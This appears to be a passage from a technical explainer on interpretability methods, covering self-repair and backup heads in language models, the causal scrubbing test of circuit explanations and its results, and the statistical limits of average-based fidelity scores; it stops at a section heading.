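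*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much the backup heads compensate when the Name Mover heads are removed. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Freezing the backups at their usual outputs while removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response offsets some of the damage.

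The paper's search method, which recovered most of these heads, measures each head's effect with and without the Name Movers in place, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the Name Movers are removed. The paper also proves that some comparison of this kind is necessary, because a backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations and derivatives in the intact network, and ablating either one alone may have no effect. The method takes little compute because it does not try every subset, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method identified the backups less well than chance, scoring about 0.40.

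On the same task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' activations with those from a three-name prompt. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it more, by 4.75. The other 118 heads account for the gap. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they seem helpful. But replacing them raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, so they must have been favouring the wrong name. The usual test of a circuit leaves the circuit intact and therefore measures only the first effect.

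The results also cast doubt on how well the name "backup" fits. Three of the four backups that resemble Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. The effects of some other backups did change. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting performance by 0.36 to improving it by 0.24. *Conditional Co-Ablation* mainly replaced heads with zeros and used a different measure of their effects, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, the eight heads probably don't share one mechanism.

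### Self-repair in other networks

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it also occurs in models other than GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues resampled whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from training with dropout, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it, so dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

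In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resampled single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If resampling reduces a head's direct effect on that logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers. It was usually partial but sometimes more than made up for the loss, and it could vary widely between tokens for the same head.

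Some of this self-repair has little to do with backups. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling alone makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part comes from components that normally oppose the one removed. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In IOI, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the Name Movers to the two Negative Name Mover Heads.

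Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism is the general explanation. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A backup that switches on when something breaks should do little at first and then jump. A component that always opposes those neurons should change in proportion to how far their activations move:

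contribution = baseline + γλ

λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 after a full swap, and a negative γ means the component opposes the neurons. Of 81 later components that could respond, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven had a negative γ.

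This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components Ahmad and colleagues studied, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. Their main experiments cover one task and one token position, and they chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Three of the ten IOI heads did not fit the pattern. The gradual growth that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reported as more Name Movers were removed is compatible with either account.

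The answer affects what belongs in an explanation. An explanation of the intact network can reasonably leave out backups that are dormant until something breaks. But if the supposed backups are always active and counteract another component, the explanation must include them, even though they look like backups when that component is replaced.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is manageable when finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and incomplete repair still leaves them visible. They are less confident about borderline components, and about narrow tasks where the repair may be complete. They suggest using path patching to keep the network closer to its normal state. Patching only a head's direct connection to the output avoids self-repair because later heads and MLPs never receive the replacement, but it also misses the head's effects through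 them.

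## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation at once

Path patching tests which parts of a network matter, but an explanation often also includes a claim about what those parts represent. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to carry information about which name was repeated. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in December 2022, tests both kinds of claim together and gives the whole explanation a single score. Each run randomly replaces activations throughout the network, using only replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

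### Writing down the explanation

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- a graph G that gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset
- an interpretation graph I, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3
- a map c from I into G, which matches each node of I with a different node of G, and each edge of I with an edge of G

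G usually includes the correct label and the loss function, so its output is the network's loss. Under the hypothesis, any node of G with no counterpart in I is unimportant.

Researchers can rewrite G in any way that leaves its output unchanged. Suppose they think that a component's activation a encodes some quantity through a formula φ. They can split the activation into two terms,

a = φ + (a − φ)

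and claim that only φ matters. The test then replaces a − φ, the formula's error, with its value on another input.

Causal scrubbing tests only whether two inputs that get the same answer in I are interchangeable at the matching node of G. The map c doesn't specify how to turn an answer such as "yes" into an activation. Redwood Research considers this interchangeability test sufficient for the hypotheses it wants to examine, but not for ruling out every incorrect one.

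### An example with three numbers

In Redwood Research's example, each input consists of three numbers and a label. Components A, B and C all receive the three numbers, and D combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is, and that the third number and C don't matter.

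This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

- Equivalent activations: the first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work as well as its activation on the other. The same is true of D, but not of B.
- Unimportant activations: C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that A receives.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making both kinds of replacement as it goes. One run might look like this:

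1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label True.
2. For D, pick a random input that also has at least one of its first two numbers above 3, such as (8, 0, 4). A and B now have to match (8, 0, 4) instead of (5, 6, 7).
3. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one whose second number is not above 3, such as (2, 3, 8). For C, pick any input, such as (1, 9, 2).
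4. Keep the 4 for A and the 3 for B, and take the other numbers from further random inputs. A might receive (4, 2, 8) and B might receive (9, 3, 1).
5. Run A, B and C on these inputs, pass the results to D, and score the output against the reference label, True.

None of the original numbers is left, and the second number is no longer above 3. This should not matter if the hypothesis is right, because one number above 3 is enough. But if D needs both numbers above 3, or responds to how large the first one is, the replacements will disturb it. The researcher repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with that of the intact network.

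Causal scrubbing takes all the unimportant inputs to a given node from the same source input, but uses different source inputs for different nodes. If every unimportant input had its own source, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, such as whether an attention layer counts as one node or eight. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching uses a single source for all unimportant inputs, which preserves more of the relationships between them.

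### What Redwood Research proved

In an appendix, Redwood Research proves two results about how the algorithm chooses inputs. Both results apply to the tree version of the graph, in which every path has its own copy of the input.

One result is that the inputs to each node of the interpretation keep their joint distribution. Suppose a node has parents p₁, …, pₖ in I, which take the values ṽ₁, …, ṽₖ in a scrubbed run. Then

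P(ṽ₁ = v₁, …, ṽₖ = vₖ) = P(p₁(x) = v₁, …, pₖ(x) = vₖ)

where x is a single random input from the dataset. The reason is that each source input, considered alone, is an ordinary random draw from the dataset. If we draw an input at random and then swap it for a random one with the same answer, every input is as likely to come up as it was before the swap. The argument applies again at each step down the tree.

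For example, suppose the first two numbers are always equal in the dataset, so either both are above 3 or neither is. The answers that A and B represent still match in every scrubbed run. But A may receive a 4 while B receives a 9, because the hypothesis does not include the fact that the numbers are equal.

The other result is that the inputs are as random as this constraint allows. Let Q be a joint distribution over the n copies of the input, with entropy

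H(Q) = −Σ Q(x₁, …, xₙ) ln Q(x₁, …, xₙ)

Causal scrubbing uses a distribution with the highest entropy of all those that satisfy the constraint at every node. This distribution is unique if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any other choice would preserve some relationship between the inputs that is not part of the hypothesis.

These results describe which inputs the algorithm chooses, not how the network responds to them, so they do not guarantee that an incorrect hypothesis will fail. In the extreme case, a hypothesis under which every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it always gets a perfect score. A good score is therefore more impressive for a more specific hypothesis. Redwood Research considered rewarding specific explanations by limiting how far a hypothesis may reduce the entropy, but had not worked this out.

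### Cost and data

The algorithm visits each node of I once for every path from that node to the output, so the number of visits can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. If an interpretation has ten layers of three nodes, with each node connected to every node in the next layer, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths from input to output. In the comments on the original post, an author confirmed that this was a known problem and said there had been several attempts to fix it.

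The dataset may also contain too few matching inputs. Redwood Research describes a hypothesis about passages with a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular surname at three others. Web text probably contains only one such passage, so there would be nothing to swap it with. Continuous quantities cause a similar difficulty because the algorithm requires an exact match. For example, if a component encodes temperature, the algorithm will not swap its activation at 20.0 degrees for its activation at 20.1, although most researchers would expect that swap to be harmless. Redwood Research experimented with a version in which hypotheses can assign different probabilities to different swaps, but some conceptual problems remained.

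### Results for a parenthesis checker

Redwood Research reports its results as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original) × 100%

L_original is the intact network's average loss, L_scrubbed is the average loss in the scrubbed runs, and L_shuffled is the loss when the labels are randomly shuffled. A score of 0% is therefore what a network would get if its answers were as confident as usual but unrelated to the questions.

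Loss recovered can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. It exceeds 100% if the scrubbed network does better than the original, which can happen when the replacements remove something that was hurting performance. It is negative if the scrubbed network does worse than it would with shuffled labels.

One test used a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis combined three claims:

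1. Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with "(" and has equal numbers of "(" and ")". The other, the depth head, checks that the nesting depth is never negative.
2. The two counting heads rely only on what they read at the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of open parentheses in the string.
3. The depth head reads every position, and what matters at each one is whether the nesting depth there is negative.

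| Claims tested | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more replacements. With all three claims, a run can combine up to 51 inputs, 42 of which go to the depth head. This test is especially severe for that head because it rejects a string at a sign of imbalance in any one position, so a single misleading replacement can make it reject a balanced string. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably accurate but wrong or incomplete in several subtle ways.

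The scores were more useful for comparing hypotheses than for judging any one of them. An early version of claim 1 left out the check that the string starts with "(" and still recovered 88%. The omission became clear only when adding the check raised the score to 93%. For claim 2, the researchers replaced the earlier head's stored proportion with its value on a random string. The score fell from 88% to 84%, so most of the 88% did not depend on the claim about that head.

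### Results for induction

Redwood Research also tested the usual account of induction, in which induction heads rely on the output of a previous-token head. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) describes the experiments, which used a two-layer attention-only model. The test passages ended in tokens after which induction often helps.

These experiments use a different scale, on which 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.160 nats and 0% is the loss of 0.213 nats when the induction heads process an unrelated passage. The hypotheses listed only which connections mattered and made no use of equivalent activations, so the experiments are close to path patching.

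The researchers tested their claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also other first-layer heads' typical contribution from the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
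| Also the full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but treating three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The final version recovered 86%, down from 91% for the previous version, but the researchers preferred it because it was more specific. The previous version left four heads intact. The final version includes the claim that three of them attend to repeated copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the token itself.

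In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the usual account, 51% × 79% × 90% is 36%, and the measured score was 35%. This may be a coincidence, but if the pattern held more generally, an explanation that recovered 90% on each of ten separate claims would recover only about 35% in a test of all ten together.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

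Causal abstraction is a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a common framework for interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing. A central technique is the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation in the network with its value on another input, called the source input. The researcher makes the matching change in the interpretation and checks whether its output still matches the network's.

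In the three-number example, suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 7) and A's replacement comes from (2, 0, 4). The interpretation's answer changes from True to False because neither of the first two numbers now counts as greater than 3, so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement, since it uses only replacements that should preserve the network's behaviour. Causal abstraction also tests whether the output changes when it should.

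Interchange interventions can reject some empty explanations that causal scrubbing accepts. In one such explanation, every node passes on the whole input and the last one works out the answer. Causal scrubbing permits no replacements here, so it accepts the explanation whatever the network does. An interchange intervention would replace an intermediate activation with the one from a source input. If the explanation were right, the network's answer would change to the source input's answer, which would not happen in most networks.

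Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it can send a component's activation on one input to one destination and its activation on a different input to another. Ordinary interchange interventions replace the activation everywhere at once, so they can miss a mistake about which connection matters. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each approach accepts some explanations that the others reject.

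A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested adding replacements that should change the network's behaviour. One author replied that this might be a good idea, but that such replacements could take the network so far from its normal operation that a correct explanation might fail. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to ordinary causal scrubbing, which can combine activations from dozens of unrelated inputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an interpretability survey, describes causal scrubbing as making fewer interventions than other methods because of its restrictions. Causal scrubbing does allow fewer kinds of replacement, but it can make a great many of them in a single run.

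### How to interpret a score

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tested causal scrubbing on synthetic graphs whose true structure was known. The method identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but it also accepted some false ones, for example when gains on some inputs cancelled losses on others.

In a comment on that post, one of the method's authors suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute what the hypothesis predicts about how well the network would perform if it relied only on the relationships the hypothesis includes. If the prediction is wrong, the hypothesis has missed something, but this is only one test, and an incorrect hypothesis might also pass it.

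A prediction that is only partly right is harder to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, another co-author, named this as the project's biggest regret: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." With a score of 95%, it would have been tempting to call an explanation basically correct. Scores like 20% or 50% could mean that an explanation is right apart from minor factors, or that it is too incomplete to help make advanced AI systems safe. Shlegeris had at first taken the low scores as a sign of serious failure but had since become much less sure.

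When all three claims about the parenthesis checker were tested together, the scrubbed network recovered 72% and had a loss of 1.22 nats. A classifier that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of strings that were balanced, would have a loss of only 0.57 nats. Judged against that classifier's loss, the explanation accounts for none of the network's success. But the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

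The two comparisons give conflicting results because the scrubbed network is still very confident when it is wrong, which greatly increases its loss. The researchers expected that adjusting its confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant classifier. The accuracy figures make this plausible, but the researchers reported no test of it.

Shlegeris proposed using loss recovered to guide the search for explanations, then judging the explanations by whether they help with some other task. For example, a researcher could use an explanation to construct inputs that fool the network, or to tell which of two mechanisms the network is using.

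A later review by Shlegeris was more pessimistic. Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available by a wide margin, but thought the project's main contribution was negative. The low scores helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models. According to the review, few others had adopted causal scrubbing because it is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field pays little attention to whether its explanations are faithful.

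One researcher who commented early on liked the method but worried that it was too strict about what counts as a genuine circuit. Another, responding to the review, pointed out that causal scrubbing had had some success on small models. Explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. These examples show that explanations can pass, but they do not contradict Shlegeris's claim, which was about larger models.

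A third commenter asked whether the pessimism also applied to circuits that specify only which parts of the network are important, not what they represent. The reply was that this probably depended on the network's architecture and on how small the circuit had to be. The question matters because circuit researchers often make only this weaker claim, and a low causal scrubbing score for a detailed explanation may be little evidence about whether the weaker claim is true.

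### Later uses and weight-sparse transformers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), a study of how the model processes sentiment, lists causal scrubbing among the methods that researchers have rarely applied to foundational questions. Its own experiments use simpler activation replacements. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the principle behind causal scrubbing, that behaviour should not change when an intervention preserves the hypothesised variable. Its data come from a random process that the researchers specify, so they can compare a proposed explanation with the true process.

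OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) offers the most direct recent comparison with causal scrubbing's standard. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance on the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

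Even so, Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". They say this standard requires activations that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable, and irrelevant activations to be replaceable with any value they normally take.

To investigate the first requirement, the researchers limited each node in a circuit to two values. This should not hurt the circuit's performance if each node only indicates whether something is present. It worked for some tasks but not for others, because some nodes have more than two meanings. For example, one node in the bracket-counting circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

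They settled for mean ablation for the second requirement because random resampling was much harder to pass. But they state that full confidence in the circuits will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

Gao and colleagues also handle overconfidence differently from Redwood Research when they score a circuit. After finding a circuit, they rescale and shift its output to minimise the loss, because the circuits are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A similar adjustment might have rescued the parenthesis checker's score, so a low loss for one of these circuits is easier to achieve than the same loss under causal scrubbing.

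Gao and colleagues also used one explanation to predict mistakes, the kind of test Shlegeris had recommended. Their bracket-counting circuit detects open brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If that is how the model works, unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment should make it treat a simple list as nested. A very long nested list should lower the average and make the model treat the list as simple.

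Both attacks succeeded, and the second also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the full model does, including on inputs unlike those used to find it. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the model can be ignored, because the predictions came from the circuit alone and would probably succeed even if other parts of the model also affected the answer.

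## Why these tests estimate an average effect and do not bound the largest one

Loss recovered, the proportion explained and average KL divergence each reduce many pairs of reference and source inputs to one number. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that most tests of this kind sample an input and an intervention, compute a score, and estimate the mean score. The mean can be small even when the effect on a few pairs is very large, so a good result does not show that the unexplained part is inert.

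### Four measures of the effect

Let f be the loss, so that D(x, x') is the change in loss for one pair. There are four natural ways to summarise D over all allowed pairs, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. the change in average loss, |E[D]|
2. the average absolute change, E|D|
3. the share of pairs with a change above some threshold t, P(|D| > t)
4. the maximum change, M = max |D|

For every pair, D lies between −|D| and |D|. Averaging over pairs puts E[D] between −E|D| and E|D|, so |E[D]| is at most E|D|. No single |D| is larger than M, so their average cannot be either. Therefore

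|E[D]| ≤ E|D| ≤ M

The share of pairs above t does not fit into this chain because it is a proportion rather than a size. If the average absolute change is small, the share must also be small. But the share limits the maximum only when it is exactly zero, in which case the maximum is at most t.

None of the inequalities works in reverse:

| Change in loss, in nats | Change in average loss | Average absolute change | Share above 1 nat | Maximum |
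|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on half the pairs, −2 on the rest | 0 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.01 on every pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 |
| 10 on one pair in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10 on one pair in a million, otherwise 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The two middle rows have the same averages, but their maximums differ by a factor of 1,000. In the last row, both averages are 1,000 times smaller than in the row above, but the maximum is the same.

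Loss recovered depends on the weakest of the four measures, the change in average loss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the average absolute change to study induction. Average KL divergence behaves like an average absolute change because KL divergence is never negative.

An average absolute change of exactly zero would bound the largest change, since D would then have to be zero on every pair that could be drawn. But real replacements nearly always change the output a little, and researchers estimate the average from a sample.

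### What resampling measures under squared error

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics, divides the variation in a model's output among the model's inputs. Under certain conditions, resampling measures exactly twice one of the standard quantities in that field.

Let f now be a numerical output instead of a loss. Let u be the unexplained activation, and let r be everything else that affects the output without passing through u, so that the output is h(r, u). Suppose u is independent of r, and u' is an independent draw from the same distribution as u.

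With r held fixed, the original output h(r, u) and the altered output h(r, u') are two independent draws from one distribution. Call them A and B, with mean μ and variance s². Then

E[(A − B)²] = E[(A − μ)²] + E[(B − μ)²] − 2E[(A − μ)(B − μ)] = 2s²

because the last term is zero for independent draws. Averaging over r gives

E[D²] = 2E[Var(h(r, u) | r)] = 2T

T is the average variance left in the output once r is fixed, which is the variance that u contributes. In sensitivity analysis, T is called the unnormalised total effect of u, and T divided by the output's variance is the total Sobol' index. In the earlier s + u example, T is v, so resampling u produced a mean squared change of 2v in the output.

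The effect is "total" because it includes interactions. Suppose the output is r × u, and r and u are each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1. Knowing u alone doesn't help predict the output, because r is equally likely to keep or flip the sign of u. But resampling u changes the output by 2 half the time, so E[D²] is 2 and T is 1, the whole variance of the output. The total effect of r is also 1, so total effects can add up to more than 100% of the variance.

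Statisticians already use this identity to estimate T. The default method in *sensobol* (2021), a package for sensitivity analysis, halves the mean squared difference between paired runs and divides it by the output's variance. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved a matching result for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A common way to measure a variable's importance in a forest is to shuffle its values across the data and see how much the squared error rises. With independent variables and enough data, the rise converges to 2T. In a version that shuffles the values differently for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error, the rise converges to T, because averaging removes the variation that the replacement values add.

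### Why independence usually fails

Drawing x' independently of x makes the replacement u' independent of r. The identity also requires the original u to be independent of r, which is rarely true in a neural network because u and r come from the same input. In IOI, for example, heads inside and outside the circuit all process the same names. Li and Janson observed that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value, which suggests that the dependence is often very strong.

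Bénard and colleagues work out what happens to the formula. With r fixed, the original and altered outputs are still independent of each other, but they no longer have the same distribution, so

E[D²] = T + T' + S

T is still the variance that the real u contributes once r is known, and T' is the variance that the replacement contributes. S is the average squared gap between the mean outputs with the real u and with the replacement, for a given r. If u and r are independent, T' equals T and S is zero.

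Suppose the output is r + u, where both terms have mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, T is 1 and E[D²] is 2. If u equals r, then r determines the output, so T is 0, but T' and S are both 1 and E[D²] is still 2. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) makes the same point about total Sobol' indices, using two inputs that each have an index of 0.5 in one case and 0 when they are perfectly correlated.

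Resampling correctly gives 2 for the copy, because the output depends on u and changes when a different value is inserted. But this result does not measure the variance that u contributes. In this case, all of it comes from combinations of r and u that the intact network never produces.

### What an average does guarantee

Markov's inequality turns an average into a limit on how common large effects are. If Z is never negative, the pairs with Z of at least t contribute at least t times their share to the mean, so

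P(Z ≥ t) ≤ E[Z] / t

If the mean KL divergence is 0.01 nats, at most 10% of pairs can have a divergence of 0.1 nats or more, at most 1% can have 1 nat or more, and at most 0.1% can have 10 nats or more. A divergence of 10 nats is very large. It would occur, for instance, if the original network was certain of the next token and the altered network gave that token a probability of 1 in 22,000.

The inequality is the tightest possible without further information, since a divergence of 10 nats on 0.1% of pairs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01. A small mean square puts a tighter limit on how often large effects occur. If the mean squared change in some output is 0.01, at most 0.01% of pairs can change by 10 or more, because the square of each such change is at least 100.

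An average limits the maximum only weakly. On N equally likely pairs, the changes add up to N times the mean, and a single pair could account for the entire sum, so the maximum can be N times the mean. For a million pairs and a mean of 0.01 nats, one pair could have a divergence of 10,000 nats, which is too high to be a practical limit. Measured gaps are much smaller. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sampled a million pairs for each of three published circuits and found maximums around three times the mean, though pairs outside the sample could be worse.

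Some scores have a fixed range, which limits the maximum by definition but can hide how bad the worst cases are. One of Asiaee's examples is a score, cut off at 0 and 1, for how much of a behaviour returns when a researcher restores some activations. The score is 0 both when the restored activations do nothing and when they push the network much further towards the wrong answer.

### What a sample adds

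The averages so far have been exact, taken over all allowed pairs. In practice, researchers test a sample, often of a few thousand pairs, and Asiaee warns that reporting a single figure from such a sample can miss rare but important failures.

For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean of n independent trials is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

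of the true mean. Estimating a mean to within 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 trials. The researcher must choose n in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment makes the interval too optimistic. Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. In another version, the researcher can concentrate on suspected failures and then reweight the results. This may expose counterexamples sooner, but the quantity it certifies is still the original average.

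Loss and KL divergence have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them without extra assumptions. A few pairs outside the sample could account for most of the true mean.

A researcher can instead count failures, after deciding what counts as one, such as a change above 1 nat. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

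p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

The same reasoning can bound a percentile. The largest of 299 independent values is at or above the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general formula, which bounds a true percentile using a slightly higher percentile of the sample. For example, the 99.95th percentile of 31,236 samples is an upper bound on the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. The formula cannot bound the maximum, which is the 100th percentile, however many samples a researcher takes.

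### A component that matters on one input in a million

In the simplified IOI network from earlier, the circuit always adds 3 to the logit difference. If the component outside the circuit normally adds nothing but subtracts 10 on one input in a million, the logit difference on that input is −7. Counting only the two names, the network then gives the right one a probability of 0.09%, while an explanation that leaves out the component predicts 95%.

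Resampling can reveal this in two ways. If the rare input is the reference, the replacement removes the −10 and the logit difference rises by 10. If it is the source, the replacement inserts the −10 into an ordinary sentence and the logit difference falls by 10. Each case occurs in about one pair in a million.

| Measure, for the logit difference | Value |
|---|---|
| Change in the average | 0 |
| Average absolute change | 0.00002 |
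| Share of pairs that change by more than 1 | 0.0002% |
| Maximum change | 10 |

The variance identity holds here because the circuit's contribution is constant and therefore independent of the component. The component contributes a variance of 0.0001, and the mean squared change is 0.0002.

A test of 10,000 independent pairs has a 98% chance of including no affected pairs. Every measure in the table, including the maximum, would then be exactly zero. By the 3/n rule, the researcher could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.03% of pairs are affected, a bound 150 times the true share. The researcher would need about 1.5 million independent pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected pair.

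Pairing each of 1,000 reference inputs with each of 1,000 source inputs also gives a million pairs, but they contain only 2,000 inputs. The chance that the rare input is among them is 0.2%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso built their samples this way, so they count a million such pairs as only 1,000 independent samples when they calculate confidence.

### The argument for averages

Redwood Research's case for relying on an average has three main premises:

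1. The behaviour that an explanation accounts for is itself an average.
2. An explanation is the best account so far, and later arguments may overturn it.
3. There is probably no efficient way to check explanations that rejects every false one.

If all three are true, a sensible test estimates the average behaviour the explanation predicts and compares it with the real average, without ruling out that someone will later find something the explanation omits.

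The premise about behaviour fits much of what interpretability researchers study. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that does modular addition, where the behaviour to explain is its low loss on a validation dataset. Redwood Research also prefers averages because some of a network's behaviour is noise, which an explanation of every individual output would have to cover. Even a network with random weights would then need a full explanation, although it does nothing interesting.

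A commenter on that post objected that two completely different functions can have the same average loss. Suppose a network computes sin(x), but the researcher scores it on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computes cos(x) has the same mean squared error over a full cycle, 0.5, so the explanation would appear perfect even though the two outputs differ by 0.90 on average and by as much as 1.41. One of the authors replied that someone who wants to know why the network outputs sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x) instead. That works if the researcher knows in advance which function to compare against, but the commenter was concerned about networks where nobody does. For those networks, it seems safer to compare the scrubbed output with the original output as well as comparing losses.

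The second premise contrasts explanations with mathematical proofs. If a statement has a valid proof, no later argument can show that it is false. Redwood Research expects explanations of networks to be weaker than proofs. This view was influenced by the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. The center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the idea with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but if we treat them as random, a tenth is the best guess until someone points out a pattern. When resampling, we similarly treat the unexplained part as unrelated to the reference input, unless the explanation includes a relationship between them.

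This seems a reasonable description of current explanations, but it limits what anyone can conclude from them. A best guess can be good enough for choosing which hypothesis to investigate next but a poor basis for deploying a system that must never fail.

The third premise is a guess by Redwood Research, which describes perfect checking as "probably NP-hard". Nobody knows an efficient general method for any NP-hard problem. An example makes the guess plausible. Suppose a component outputs 1 when its inputs satisfy a logical formula and 0 otherwise. Checking the claim that it always outputs 0 means finding out whether any inputs satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-hard problem. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and perhaps only one makes the component output 1.

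That example concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be much easier. A test can also avoid accepting false explanations if it is allowed to reject some true ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) similarly uses automated verification, requiring a circuit in a vision model to stay accurate for every activation that the unexplained part can produce on inputs in a given region. So the premise is a good reason not to expect a perfect test for every network, but it does not rule out all worst-case tests.

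### The objection about rare inputs

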